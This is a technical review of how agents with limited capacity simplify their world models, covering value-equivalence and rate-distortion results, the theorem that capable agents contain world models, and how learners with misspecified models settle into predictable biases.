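| $\mathbb E_k$ | The average according to the agent's beliefs at the start of episode $k$ |
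| $D$ | The largest average error that the agent will tolerate |
| $\mathbb I_k$ | Mutual information: how much the simplified model reveals about the true environment, given the same beliefs |
| $\inf$ | The lowest value that any permitted model can reach or approach |

*Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the mutual information between the environment and the simplified model as an average Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how badly a probability distribution $Q$ predicts data drawn from another distribution $P$. For finitely many outcomes it equals $\sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, which is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. Here $P$ is what the agent would believe about the environment if it knew the simplified model, and $Q$ is what it believes without knowing it. A simplified model that rules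 out many possible environments therefore takes many bits.

At $D = 0$ the agent needs exact value equivalence. As $D$ grows, it can leave out more detail, until it need not keep any. Arumugam and Van Roy also proved that shrinking $\Pi$ or $\mathcal V$ never increases the number of bits required. A designer can instead fix the number of bits the agent can store and solve for the smallest error this allows.

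They also bound how much reward the agent loses by simplifying. Suppose an episode lasts $H$ steps, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, $\Pi$ includes every deterministic policy, and $\mathcal V$ includes the value functions of the policies under consideration. Then settling for the simplified model adds at most $2H\sqrt D$ per episode to the agent's average shortfall from the best policy. With 10 steps and $D = 0.0001$, this is 0.2, when the maximum reward per episode is 10. The agent also loses some reward while it is still learning the simplified model.

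Arumugam and Van Roy's main example is an agent that acts in many small worlds at once. Every action takes effect in all of them, and the reward in the $n$th world is at most $1/n$. A standard learning agent keeps trying to learn about every world, however small its reward. Their agent learns about the first few and ignores the rest, because their contribution is supposed to be negligible. Each ignored world does contribute little, but their combined contribution may be large. With a million worlds, the first hundred can yield a total reward of at most about 5.2 per step, while the others can yield up to about 9.2. A person who judges omitted details one at a time could easily miss this total. The formal criterion includes it, so in such a case the agent would have to keep more worlds or tolerate a larger error.

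### When the goal changes

Suppose each day is equally likely to be rainy or dry and, independently, equally likely to be windy or calm. Each morning an agent hears a perfect forecast of both but can remember only one. Later it earns 10 points for getting the rain right and 1 point for getting the wind right. It has to guess the one it didn't remember, and that guess is right half the time.

| Feature stored | Rain worth 10, wind worth 1 | Rain worth 1, wind worth 10 |
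| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Wind | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 |

A well-adapted agent stores the rain and averages 10.5 points out of 11 a day. If rain and wind swap point values and the agent carries on as before, its average falls to 6. Its knowledge hasn't changed, and it still gets the wind wrong on half of all days, but it now loses an average of 5 points a day to these errors instead of half a point.

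Errors that went unnoticed under one goal should hurt performance under another if the new goal depends on something the agent left out. An observer who knows both goals and what the agent stores can predict this loss. The agent's past results are a poor basis for this prediction, because an agent can earn 95% of the available points while knowing nothing about the wind.

Knowing that a swap might happen doesn't always prevent the loss. If an agent knew there was a 40% chance of a swap but had to choose what to store beforehand, it would still do better to store the rain, averaging 8.7 points against 7.8 for storing the wind.

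How long the damage lasts depends on whether the agent can recover the missing detail. An agent that still hears both forecasts can start remembering the wind the next morning and return to 10.5 points. Participants in the maze experiments could likewise recover missing details at the start of each maze, since they could look at it afresh. But an agent that has stopped observing the wind, or has learned a world model that cannot represent it, must first discover what is missing.

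### Can an agent find the best simplification?

The obvious objection is that an agent would need the full model to choose the best simplified one, because the value of a construal, $U(\pi_c)$, depends on the real transition probabilities. Ho and colleagues calculated this value for all 128 subsets of seven obstacles, computing a policy for each subset and evaluating it in the real maze. An agent that did this would do much more computation than one that planned once with all seven obstacles. Simon made a similar complaint about optimal search.

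Ho and colleagues use this calculation to define a good construal. They don't claim that people do the calculation. An experimenter who has the full maze can still use the theory to predict what people will notice, but the theory doesn't explain how a limited agent could find a good construal.

In simple cases, other methods take less computation. In the invented maze, an agent could start with no obstacles in its construal and plan the direct route. It would look along that route, find A, add it to the construal and plan again. It would then look along the detour, find it clear and stop. The agent plans only twice and never has to look at B. The participants who uncovered obstacles with the mouse may have done something like this, though the results don't show which method they used. The method works only if looking ahead takes little effort, and the agent may add obstacles that turn out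 not to matter.

Arumugam and Van Roy reply to the objection by having the agent compress its own beliefs, so it never needs to know the true environment. At the start of each episode, the agent works out the best compression given its current beliefs. It draws one plausible environment from those beliefs, compresses it, and follows the best policy for the compressed version. Then it updates its beliefs based on what happened and starts again.

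However, it does need beliefs about complete environments, which can take up more room than a single complete model. This reply addresses Simon's limit on knowledge but not his limit on computation. Arumugam and Van Roy acknowledge that representing such beliefs, computing the best compression and planning in the sampled environments are all hard in large problems, and they leave a practical version to future work.

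On small problems an agent can approximate the calculation. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, describe an algorithm that does this using samples from the agent's beliefs. It limits how much the agent's actions depend on its beliefs, aiming to maximise expected reward minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of information that passes from beliefs to actions. They tested it on three options that the agent believed had average rewards of −1, 0 and 1, with considerable uncertainty about each. As the penalty rose, the algorithm first stopped choosing the worst option and then chose only the best. At the highest penalties it chose at random.

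That last result can't be the best simplification, because always choosing the option with the highest expected payoff pays more than choosing at random and also uses no information about which environment is the real one. The algorithm is meant to find the best simplification but missed it with only three options, probably because it starts from random choice and stopped after too few rounds of improvement.

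More recent work has the agent build its model up from small pieces. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, start from evidence that people plan with simplified models made for the task at hand, for which they cite Ho and colleagues and also *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026). They propose that an agent should add a detail if it expands the range of goals the agent can plan for and reach. When nobody can list all the possible details or goals, they estimate the worth of a candidate detail $\sigma$ as

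$$\hat V(\sigma) = \hat q(\sigma) \sum_{g \in W(\sigma)} \big[\hat p(g \mid M \cup \{\sigma\}) - \hat p(g \mid M)\big] - \lambda c_\sigma.$$

$M$ is the current model and $\hat q(\sigma)$ is the estimated chance that the new detail is valid. $W(\sigma)$ is a sample of goals that the agent can't yet reach but might reach with the detail, and $\hat p$ is the agent's success rate when it tries them. The last term is a penalty for keeping the detail. The whole expression, like the value of a construal, is a gain in real performance minus a penalty. But here the agent measures the gain by acting, so it doesn't need a full model to calculate it.

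Dai and colleagues tested the idea on 70 people with an invented alchemy task. Participants changed the temperature, colour or weight of some flasks, observed how other flasks responded, and then used what they learned to reach set goals. At each step they chose a coarse, medium or fine reading. Fine readings distinguished more values but contained more noise, and medium ones were the best choice under the theory. The share of medium choices rose from 35% to 46% over the four tasks, while coarse choices fell from 25% to 17%. People who used medium readings more often reached somewhat more goals, but the correlation was only .24. Participants also only had to choose among three given levels of detail, which is much easier than inventing a description of the world.

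In simulations, the researchers could directly set the rule agents used to choose readings. Agents that used the proposed rule scored .70 out of 1 at recovering the causal structure of new tasks, compared with .43 for agents that chose readings for their expected information and .38 for agents that chose at random. The choice of readings also depended on the amount of data. In a version where coarse readings were the most reliable, agents with 1,000 trials per task still chose fine readings 91% of the time, because they could average out the noise. With only 20 trials, they chose coarse readings 59% of the time. Similarly, the house owner in the example benefits from separate seasonal averages only once there are enough offers.

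In a further experiment, set in two kinds of simple grid world, a language model proposed new concepts and rules, and the agent kept only those useful enough to be worth storing. It succeeded on 47% of new tasks in one kind of world and 48% in the other. A version that kept every reliable proposal succeeded on only 3% and 6%. So storing everything in case the goal changes can be worse than being selective. The language model gave the agent a good deal of help, though, because it had already learned from human writing which concepts tend to be useful. Dai and colleagues call these results preliminary.

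One new task required the agent to put certain objects next to each other. Every practice goal had concerned a single object or the agent's own state, so the concept "next to" could never help with one, and the agent succeeded at the new task less than 15% of the time. This fits the rain and wind example, but it is weak confirmation. Every other method in the comparison also stayed below 15%, including those that did not select concepts by their usefulness for the practice goals, so the task may just have been hard.

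## How accurate a good-enough agent's model must be

Even when an agent keeps the right details, it can get their probabilities wrong. An agent that accepts failing fairly often might seem able to manage with rough estimates. An observer who knew how rough those estimates could be could put a limit on the agent's errors.

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published an early result of this kind, the good regulator theorem. It is usually summarized as the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that the proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its system as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning it never chooses at random. Conant and Ashby then counted this policy as the model, even though the policy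 might be to take the same action in every situation.

Richens and colleagues proved the stronger result that anyone who knows how a sufficiently capable agent would act can calculate its environment's transition probabilities to within a stated error.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many situations and at least two actions. The transition probabilities stay the same over time, the agent can see which situation it is in, and it can get from any situation to any other. Selling a single house breaks this last condition, because the agent can't return to the situation before the sale.

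The agent receives a goal and then acts. The simplest goals name situations or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the agent can satisfy a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. Depth differs from the planning horizon because a single "eventually" goal can take any number of steps.

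The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal $\psi$ of depth $n$ or less,

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi'),$$

where $P(\psi \mid \pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ achieves the goal. This standard is relative. If even the best policy achieves a goal only 20% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ needs to achieve it 10% of the time.

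Let $p$ be any one of the environment's transition probabilities. If the agent's policy is deterministic and $n > 1$, the policy determines an estimate $\hat p$ of it, with

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

| Failure rate $\delta$ | Depth $n$ | Largest error if the true probability is 0.5 | If it is 0.1 | If it is 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.248 | 0.149 | 0.049 |
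| 0.5 | 10 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.075 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.101 | 0.060 | 0.020 |

Raising the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.5 loosens the limit on the model's error by about a third, while cutting the depth from 100 to 10 more than triples the limit. Even if an agent has a failure rate of 0.99, its model's errors can be at most 0.05 if it maintains that rate at a depth of 20,001. This limit applies to each transition probability separately, whereas value equivalence restricts a model only through its value updates.

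An agent must keep its errors within this limit to meet the standard, but doing so does not guarantee that it will.

### How choices reveal a probability

An invented example shows how the proof works. An angler catches a fish on 30% of casts, and an observer wants to find out this figure. The observer offers two tasks. The angler can put on a red hat and then try to catch at most $k$ fish in ten casts, or put on a blue hat and then try to catch more than $k$. Putting on a hat is the angler's first action, so the hat's color shows which task the angler has chosen.

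Because there is no deadline and the angler can always get back to the pool, the best possible chance of success depends only on the catch rate and $k$.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ catches (red) | Chance of more than $k$ (blue) | Permitted hat if $\delta = 0.1$ | Permitted hat if $\delta = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Blue | Blue |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Blue | Either |
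| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Red | Either |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Red | Red |

The observer raises $k$ from zero until the angler switches from blue to red, then divides the value of $k$ at the switch by the number of casts. With $\delta = 0.1$, the switch has to come at $k = 3$, which gives the correct estimate of 0.3. With $\delta = 0.5$, it can come at $k = 2$, 3 or 4, so the estimate can be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

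In general, let there be $m$ casts, a catch rate $p$ and a change of hat at $k^*$. A failure rate of $\delta$ forces the chance of at most $k^*$ catches and the chance of at least $k^*$ catches to be no lower than $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$ each. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then gives

$$|k^* - mp| \le \sqrt{\frac{mp(1-p)}{1-\delta}}.$$

Dividing by $m$ gives the error in the estimate. The task has one simple goal for the hat and two for each cast, so its depth is $n = 2m+1$, and substituting this produces the theorem. The observer repeats the procedure for every situation, action and next situation. The agent therefore only has to be good at these either-or tasks, not at every composite goal.

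The results for $\delta = 0.5$ depend on the rule against random choice. An angler who tossed a coin to pick the hat, and then did the chosen task as well as possible, would succeed half the time for every $k$. That is at least half the best possible success rate, but the choice of hat would give no information about the pool. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, but only for failure rates below 0.5. Cifuentes attributes this restriction to the proof's use of two-way choices, so tasks with more alternatives might still provide some information at higher failure rates. The extension also gives a looser limit on the error, 0.12 compared with 0.07 in the original, for 50 trials, $\delta = 0.1$ and a true probability of 0.5.

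### Failure rate and aspiration level

Simon's aspiration level and the failure rate both describe how much shortfall is tolerable. The agent uses an aspiration level as part of a rule for when to stop searching, while a failure rate is measured against the best possible results. The agent doesn't need to know its failure rate and usually couldn't calculate it.

The house sale shows how much the two can differ. As before, the owner gets one offer on each of two days, and offers are spread evenly from 10,000 to 20,000 dollars. An owner who takes the first offer of at least 15,000 dollars gets that much or more 75% of the time. No policy does better, so for this goal the satisficer has a failure rate of zero. If the goal is at least 18,000 dollars, the same owner succeeds 30% of the time and the best policy 36%, which is a failure rate of one sixth.

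This owner is optimal for the first goal without knowing anything about the distribution of offers. So a high standard of success doesn't by itself require an accurate model. In the theorem, the agent needs one mainly because the range of goals includes many choices that are hard to get right without knowing the probabilities.

An agent may need little information about its environment to pursue a single goal. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), an observer who starts out completely ignorant of the environment gains exactly $N \log_2 M$ bits about it from learning the optimal deterministic policy, where $N$ is the number of situations and $M$ the number of actions, for a very broad class of rewards. With 20 situations and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, although the environment can have 1,900 independent transition probabilities.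 The paper does not establish how much a nearly optimal policy would reveal.

### Where the theorem does not apply

An agent that cares only about immediate outcomes can choose well without knowing the transition probabilities. An angler with time for one cast should pick the pool with the higher catch rate, whether the two pools' rates are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal policy for such goals places no useful bound on any transition probability.

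An agent can also overlook rare transitions. Suppose 1% of casts catch a pike, and the tasks now concern the number of pike caught in 50 casts. The chance of catching none is about 61%, so even a perfect angler picks the red hat for every $k$, including zero. An angler who believed there were no pike would make the same choices. These tasks distinguish the two beliefs only with 69 or more casts, which requires a depth of at least 139. In the table above, an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ and $n = 100$ may be wrong by 0.02 about an event whose probability is 0.01. The failure rate also does not depend on the stakes, so the overlooked event could be as serious as a flood.

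Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent fully observes its situation. Cifuentes recovered the transition probabilities without this assumption, even for an agent that observes nothing. An angler who never learns what is on the line still has to pick a hat, and the best choice still depends on the catch rate. This works only because the tasks refer to actual catches. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent that observes nothing need not know anything about its environment. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

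An agent can also have accurate transition probabilities and be wrong about causes. Richens and colleagues point out that these probabilities generally don't determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Someone who correctly predicts both the barometer reading and the rain might think that a low reading causes rain, and would then predict the weather wrongly if a neighbour tampered with the barometer.

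An agent may not use the model that an observer can recover from its policy. The policy could be an enormous table with an action for every goal and history. An observer could calculate the catch rate from this table, but the table is not a world model because nothing in it predicts a catch. Richens and colleagues accept that they have not shown how, or whether, the agent uses its model. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) titled the conference version *General agents need world models*, but "contain" fits the proof better than "need". To find out whether a neural network has a working model, researchers have to examine its internal activity.

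The recovered probabilities are also not always the agent's beliefs. An angler may know the catch rate but choose the wrong hat because of an arithmetic mistake. But if the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true.

### Accuracy in some places and not others

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the requirement that an agent meet a single failure rate on every goal. An agent might achieve some goal 95% as often as the best policy. If a longer goal requires the same success 14 times and the agent does no better on any repetition, its relative success falls below half. Lu and colleagues conclude that any suboptimal agent will exceed any given failure rate once goals are deep enough.

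Their proof covers only deterministic agents without memory, which choose actions based on the current situation and the goal. These agents fail completely at some very short goals, such as taking one action on the first visit to a place and a different one on the second. The proof therefore has little bearing on agents with memory, which the original theorem allows. But the practical point seems right. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions, and at every depth the agents failed completely at some goals. This means $\delta = 1$, where the theorem sets no limit on the error. The probabilities recovered from the agents still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents mastered deeper goals.

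Lu and colleagues' alternative is to assess one transition at a time. The observer asks the agent to choose between exactly $r$ and exactly $r+1$ occurrences in $m$ trials. If the agent's failure rate on these tasks is at most $\delta$, and $\delta$ is below 0.5, the error for a transition with true probability $p$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(m+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

With 50 trials, which means a depth of 101, and $p = 0.5$, the two limits compare as follows.

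| Failure rate | Lu and colleagues | Richens and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.079 |

The new limit is much tighter for agents that rarely fail and looser for the rest. It eventually stops improving as the number of trials grows, because its second term doesn't shrink. Lu and colleagues report a larger advantage than this table shows, partly because they use the same $n$ in both formulas, although $n$ counts trials in one and simple goals in the other.

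To certify a transition, the observer must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. An observer who knows the true probability could find the agent's error by subtraction, so the certificate is mainly useful for showing where the agent is reliable. In tests on ten simulated agents, about 29% of transitions passed with $\delta = 0.1$ and 100 trials, and about 7% with $\delta = 0.01$. Certified transitions had smaller errors than the others, but part of this difference follows from the certification rule, which passes a transition only if its true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices.

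Lu and colleagues give a more informative demonstration in a maze of 625 cells. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they put these at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

Lu and colleagues also warn against inferring a model from behaviour by assuming that the agent is competent. If an agent really fails at a rate above $\gamma$, any model in which it seems to fail at a rate of at most $\delta < \gamma$ must be wrong about something. For a goal of depth $n$ that the best policy always achieves, the model's largest error in the predicted distribution of next situations must exceed $(\gamma-\delta)/((2-\delta)n)$. They also claim that there is always a model in which the agent seems this competent. That can't be right for every goal, because if the goal is to raise its left hand and the agent raises its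 right, it fails in every model.

### The size of an error and its direction

Both limits apply to the absolute size of an error, so they don't determine its direction. Suppose two anglers have a failure rate of 0.5, and one changes hats at two catches and the other at four. The first acts as though the catch rate were 20% and the second as though it were 40%. If their predictions match their choices, both have a systematic distortion at this pool, in opposite directions, and both meet the same standard. An observer who knows only the failure rate and the depth can't tell which angler is which. Under the formula, errors can be largest in absolute terms for probabilities near one half, and largest relative to the true probability for rare events.

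The observer has to know how the agent arrived at its estimates to predict the direction of its errors. For example, Lu and colleagues' simulated agents treated all 20 possible next situations as equally likely wherever they had no experience, each with a probability of 0.05. An observer who knows this can predict that in unfamiliar places the agents will underestimate true probabilities above 0.05 and overestimate those below it.

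## What a learner believes when every model it can hold is wrong

Lu and colleagues' agents could correct their errors about an unfamiliar place by going there more often. Experience helps less when a learner's models are misspecified, meaning that none of the models it considers is a true description of the environment. With enough data, the learner will usually still settle on one of them. An observer who knows the set of models can often work out which one, and in which direction its predictions will be wrong.

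### Berk's theorem

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and one day's weather is independent of the next. A forecaster considers only two models, one in which it rains on 10% of days and one in which it rains on 50%. The forecaster is Bayesian. Each model starts with some probability, and after each day the forecaster multiplies this by the probability that the model gave to that day's weather, then rescales so that the two add up to 1. If the models start out equally probable and 30 of the first 100 days are wet, the odds in favour of the 50% model are

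$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^{30}\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^{70} \approx 1{,}260.$$

The forecaster is now more than 99.9% sure of a false model, and more data will only make it surer. Every day, the forecaster overstates the chance of rain by 20 percentage points.

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, explain why one of two false models wins. Let $K(\theta)$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence of model $\theta$ from the truth, which measures how badly the model predicts the data. After $t$ observations, the odds between models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are roughly

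$$\frac{\mu_t(\theta_1)}{\mu_t(\theta_2)} \approx \frac{\mu_0(\theta_1)}{\mu_0(\theta_2)}\; e^{\,t\,[K(\theta_2)-K(\theta_1)]},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the learner's starting belief. The model with the smaller divergence wins even if it starts far behind, provided its starting probability isn't zero. Here the divergences are 0.154 for the 10% model and 0.082 for the 50% model. The statistician Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966: with unlimited data, a Bayesian's belief concentrates on the models in the set that have the smallest divergence from the truth.

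Both of the forecaster's models are wrong by 20 percentage points, but the 10% model has the larger divergence because it gives each wet day such a low probability. The two models fit equally well if the true rate is about 26.8%. At a true rate of 26%, the forecaster would settle on 10%, which is 16 points too low, but at 28% the forecaster would settle on 50%, which is 22 points too high. So an observer who knows both models but has only a rough idea of the climate could get the direction of the error wrong. The direction is easier to predict if the forecaster considers every rate from 50% upwards and no others. The forecaster will then settle on 50% in any drier climate and always overestimate the rate.

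The theorem needs some technical conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) shows with two examples that including the best-fitting model in the learner's starting belief isn't always enough. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to sets of models that can't be described with finitely many numbers. Esponda and Pouzo also require that at least one model give some probability to everything that can happen. If both of the forecaster's models had given rain zero probability, the first wet day would have ruled out both.

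### When the learner's actions produce the data

A forecaster can't change the weather, but most agents affect what they observe. A shop that never raises its prices doesn't see how customers respond to high prices. Esponda and Pouzo therefore weight the divergence by how often the agent takes each action:

$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_{s,x} p(s)\,\sigma(x \mid s)\; E\!\left[\ln \frac{Q(Y \mid s,x)}{Q_\theta(Y \mid s,x)}\right].$$

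Here $s$ is what the agent sees before acting, $p(s)$ is how often it sees this, and $\sigma(x \mid s)$ is the probability that its policy then picks action $x$. $Q$ is the true distribution of the outcome $Y$, and $Q_\theta$ is the distribution according to model $\theta$. For a single agent, a policy $\sigma$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that meets two conditions:

- The policy is optimal given the belief.
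- The belief gives all its probability to models that minimise $K(\sigma,\theta)$.

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, the second condition would require the belief to be correct. An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so the agent may believe anything about it that its set of models allows.

In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, based on a story by Tversky and Kahneman, an instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then sees a second performance. The two performances, $s$ and $s'$, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so feedback has no effect. The instructor wants a good second performance but loses $\kappa|s|$ in reputation for criticising an above-average performance or praising a below-average one. The best policy is therefore to praise above-average performances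 and criticise below-average ones.

The instructor, however, expects the student to repeat the first performance, apart from noise and the effect of feedback:

$$s' = s + \theta_x + \varepsilon.$$

The effects to learn are $\theta_C$ for criticism and $\theta_P$ for praise. This set of models leaves out regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad performance to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose the instructor praises performances above a cutoff $\sigma$ and criticises the rest. The best-fitting effect of criticism is the average improvement among criticised students. Their second performances average 0, so

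$$\theta_C = -E[s \mid s<\sigma] > 0, \qquad \theta_P = -E[s \mid s>\sigma] < 0.$$

The instructor concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. Criticising some good performances then seems worthwhile too, up to the point where the loss of reputation $\kappa s$ equals the apparent gain $\theta_C - \theta_P$. This moves the cutoff, which changes the data. In the table, $\kappa = 2$ and an instructor who starts out honest learns afresh under each new cutoff.

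| Cutoff | Share of students criticised | Apparent effect of criticism | Apparent effect of praise | Best cutoff given these beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | +0.80 | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 79% | +0.37 | −1.37 | 0.87 |
| 0.87 | 81% | +0.34 | −1.42 | 0.88 |
| 0.88 | 81% | +0.33 | −1.43 | 0.88 |

The last row is the equilibrium. The instructor criticises 81% of students and thinks that switching from praise to criticism improves the next performance by about 1.8 standard deviations, although the switch has no effect. As the reputation cost approaches zero, the instructor ends up criticising everyone.

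The instructor's predictions are right on average for criticised students and for praised students, but wrong for particular performances within each group. After a performance of −2, for instance, the instructor criticises and predicts −1.67, while the true average is 0. An instructor who also estimated how much of the first performance carries over would learn that none of it does, and that feedback has no effect.

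A false model doesn't always lead to bad choices. Esponda and Pouzo also consider a worker who faces a progressive income tax but believes that the marginal rate, the tax on an extra dollar, is the same at every income. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tax on an income of $z$ thousand dollars is $z^2/200$ thousand. Someone who earns 40,000 dollars pays 8,000, or 20%, but the marginal rate is 40%. If the worker thinks that tax is a fixed share of income, the best-fitting share is 20%, and the worker puts in too much effort. If the worker instead fits a straight line that need not pass through zero, its slope is 40%. This worker is also wrong about the tax schedule but chooses the right effort, because that choice depends only on the marginal rate at the worker's income.

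### An omitted variable

Suppose an outcome $Y$ depends on an action $X$ and another variable $Z$, but the learner leaves out $Z$:

$$\text{truth: } Y = \alpha + \beta X + \gamma Z + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{model: } Y = a + bX + \text{noise}.$$

When the noise is normally distributed, the model with the smallest divergence is the one that ordinary least squares would choose, and its slope is $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$. Substituting the true equation for $Y$, with $\varepsilon$ unrelated to $X$, gives

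$$b = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

The second term is the omitted-variable bias. It has the same sign as the product of $\gamma$ and the covariance. The learner overestimates the action's effect if, when it acts, $Z$ tends to be high and raises the outcome, or tends to be low and lowers the outcome. In the other two cases, the learner underestimates the effect.

A broker, for example, sells as many houses in spring as in winter. Houses sell for 800 dollars more in spring, and advertising adds 200 dollars in either season. The broker advertises 80% of spring houses and 20% of winter ones, but ignores the season when estimating the effect of advertising. Spring sales make up 80% of the advertised houses and 20% of the others, a difference of 60 percentage points. Multiplying this by 800 dollars gives a bias of 480 dollars, so the broker thinks advertising adds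 680 dollars. If the two percentages were swapped, the bias would be −480 dollars, and advertising would seem to lower the price by 280 dollars. An observer who knows the broker's habit and which season brings higher prices can predict the sign of the bias without any of these figures.

As long as the broker's habit continues, 680 dollars is a correct forecast of the price gap between advertised and unadvertised houses, but it is not a correct forecast of what would happen to prices if the broker advertised every house. If the broker chose which houses to advertise by tossing a coin, advertising would be unrelated to the season and the bias would disappear.

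The learner can also go wrong when the covariance in its data is zero. Esponda and Pouzo adapt an example from the economist Thomas Sargent in which a government tries to keep inflation and unemployment low by minimising the sum of their squares. Suppose unemployment is 6% minus half of any inflation that the public did not expect. The public correctly anticipates the government's policy, so deliberate inflation doesn't reduce unemployment and the best target is zero. The government's model omits the public's expectations. While the government holds its target steady, those expectations don't vary, and it correctly learns that an accidental extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. But it wrongly assumes that a deliberate extra point would do the same. In equilibrium it aims for 3% inflation because it thinks unemployment would rise to 7.5% at zero inflation, but unemployment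 would stay at 6% once the public expected the new policy.

### Merged situations

A salesperson's pitch succeeds on 90% of visits to small shops and 30% of visits to large ones. The salesperson keeps a single success rate for all shops. If 80% of visits are to small shops, this rate settles at

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 78\%.$$

The estimate is 12 points too low for small shops and 48 points too high for large ones. These errors cancel when weighted by the number of visits. But if the salesperson switches to 20% small shops and 80% large ones, the true overall rate falls to 42%, and the estimate is 36 points too high. In general, if the share of visits to the first kind of situation changes from $w$ to $w'$, and the success rates in the two kinds are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the estimate is too high by $(w-w')(p_1-p_2)$. An agent that moves towards situations where its action works less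 well is therefore overoptimistic.

The salesperson can learn the new rate, but slowly, because the old visits still count. After 1,000 visits under the old pattern and 1,000 under the new one, the estimate is 60%. It takes 9,000 new visits to bring the error down to 3.6 points.

The merged estimate may itself cause the change in behaviour. Suppose an order from a large shop is worth 2 and an order from a small shop is worth 1. The average visit is then worth 0.6 at a large shop and 0.9 at a small one. But the salesperson assumes the same success rate everywhere, so visits to large shops seem twice as valuable, whatever that rate is. The salesperson therefore visits only large shops and learns a rate of 30%, which is correct for them. This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and the salesperson will not learn from more visits to large shops that visits to small shops are worth 50% more.

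Spiegler (2014), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, discusses a similar error that goes back to a 1985 bargaining experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson. A buyer bids for an object without knowing what it is worth to the seller, who accepts any bid at or above that value. Suppose the seller's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, and the object is worth 30 dollars more to the buyer. A buyer who treats the sellers who accept as typical of all sellers expects to receive an object worth 80 dollars on average, and bids 40. But only sellers with values of 40 or less accept, so the objects are worth just 50 dollars to the buyer on average. The buyer expects to gain an average of 16 dollars per bid but gains only 4. The best bid is 30 dollars. If the object were worth over 50 dollars more to the buyer than to the seller, the same mistake would make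 the bid too low.

### Missing and reversed causes

Spiegler represents an agent's causal beliefs by a graph with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. In the published version of the same work, Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, the agent fits this graph to the true long-run distribution $p$ of several variables, which include the action. It works out how each variable depends on its supposed direct causes and multiplies the results:

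$$p_R(x_0,\dots,x_n) = \prod_i p\big(x_i \mid x_{R(i)}\big).$$

$R(i)$ is the set of variables with arrows into $x_i$. Each factor on the right is correct, so any error comes from how the agent combines them.

Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, works through an example about a useless dietary supplement. A person is healthy half the time, whether or not they take it. A chemical in the blood is at an abnormal level only when the person is unhealthy and hasn't taken the supplement. Health and the supplement are thus both causes of the chemical level, but the person thinks that the supplement affects the chemical, which in turn affects health:

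$$\text{truth: } a \rightarrow c \leftarrow h, \qquad \text{belief: } a \rightarrow c \rightarrow h.$$

The person estimates the chance of being healthy, $h=1$, after action $a$ as

$$p_R(h=1 \mid a) = \sum_c p(c \mid a)\,p(h=1 \mid c).$$

Let $q$ be the share of the time the person takes the supplement. An abnormal level always accompanies bad health. Among normal levels, the share with good health is $0.5/(0.5+0.5q) = 1/(1+q)$. The level is always normal with the supplement and normal half the time without it. The estimated chance of good health is therefore $1/(1+q)$ with the supplement and half that without it.

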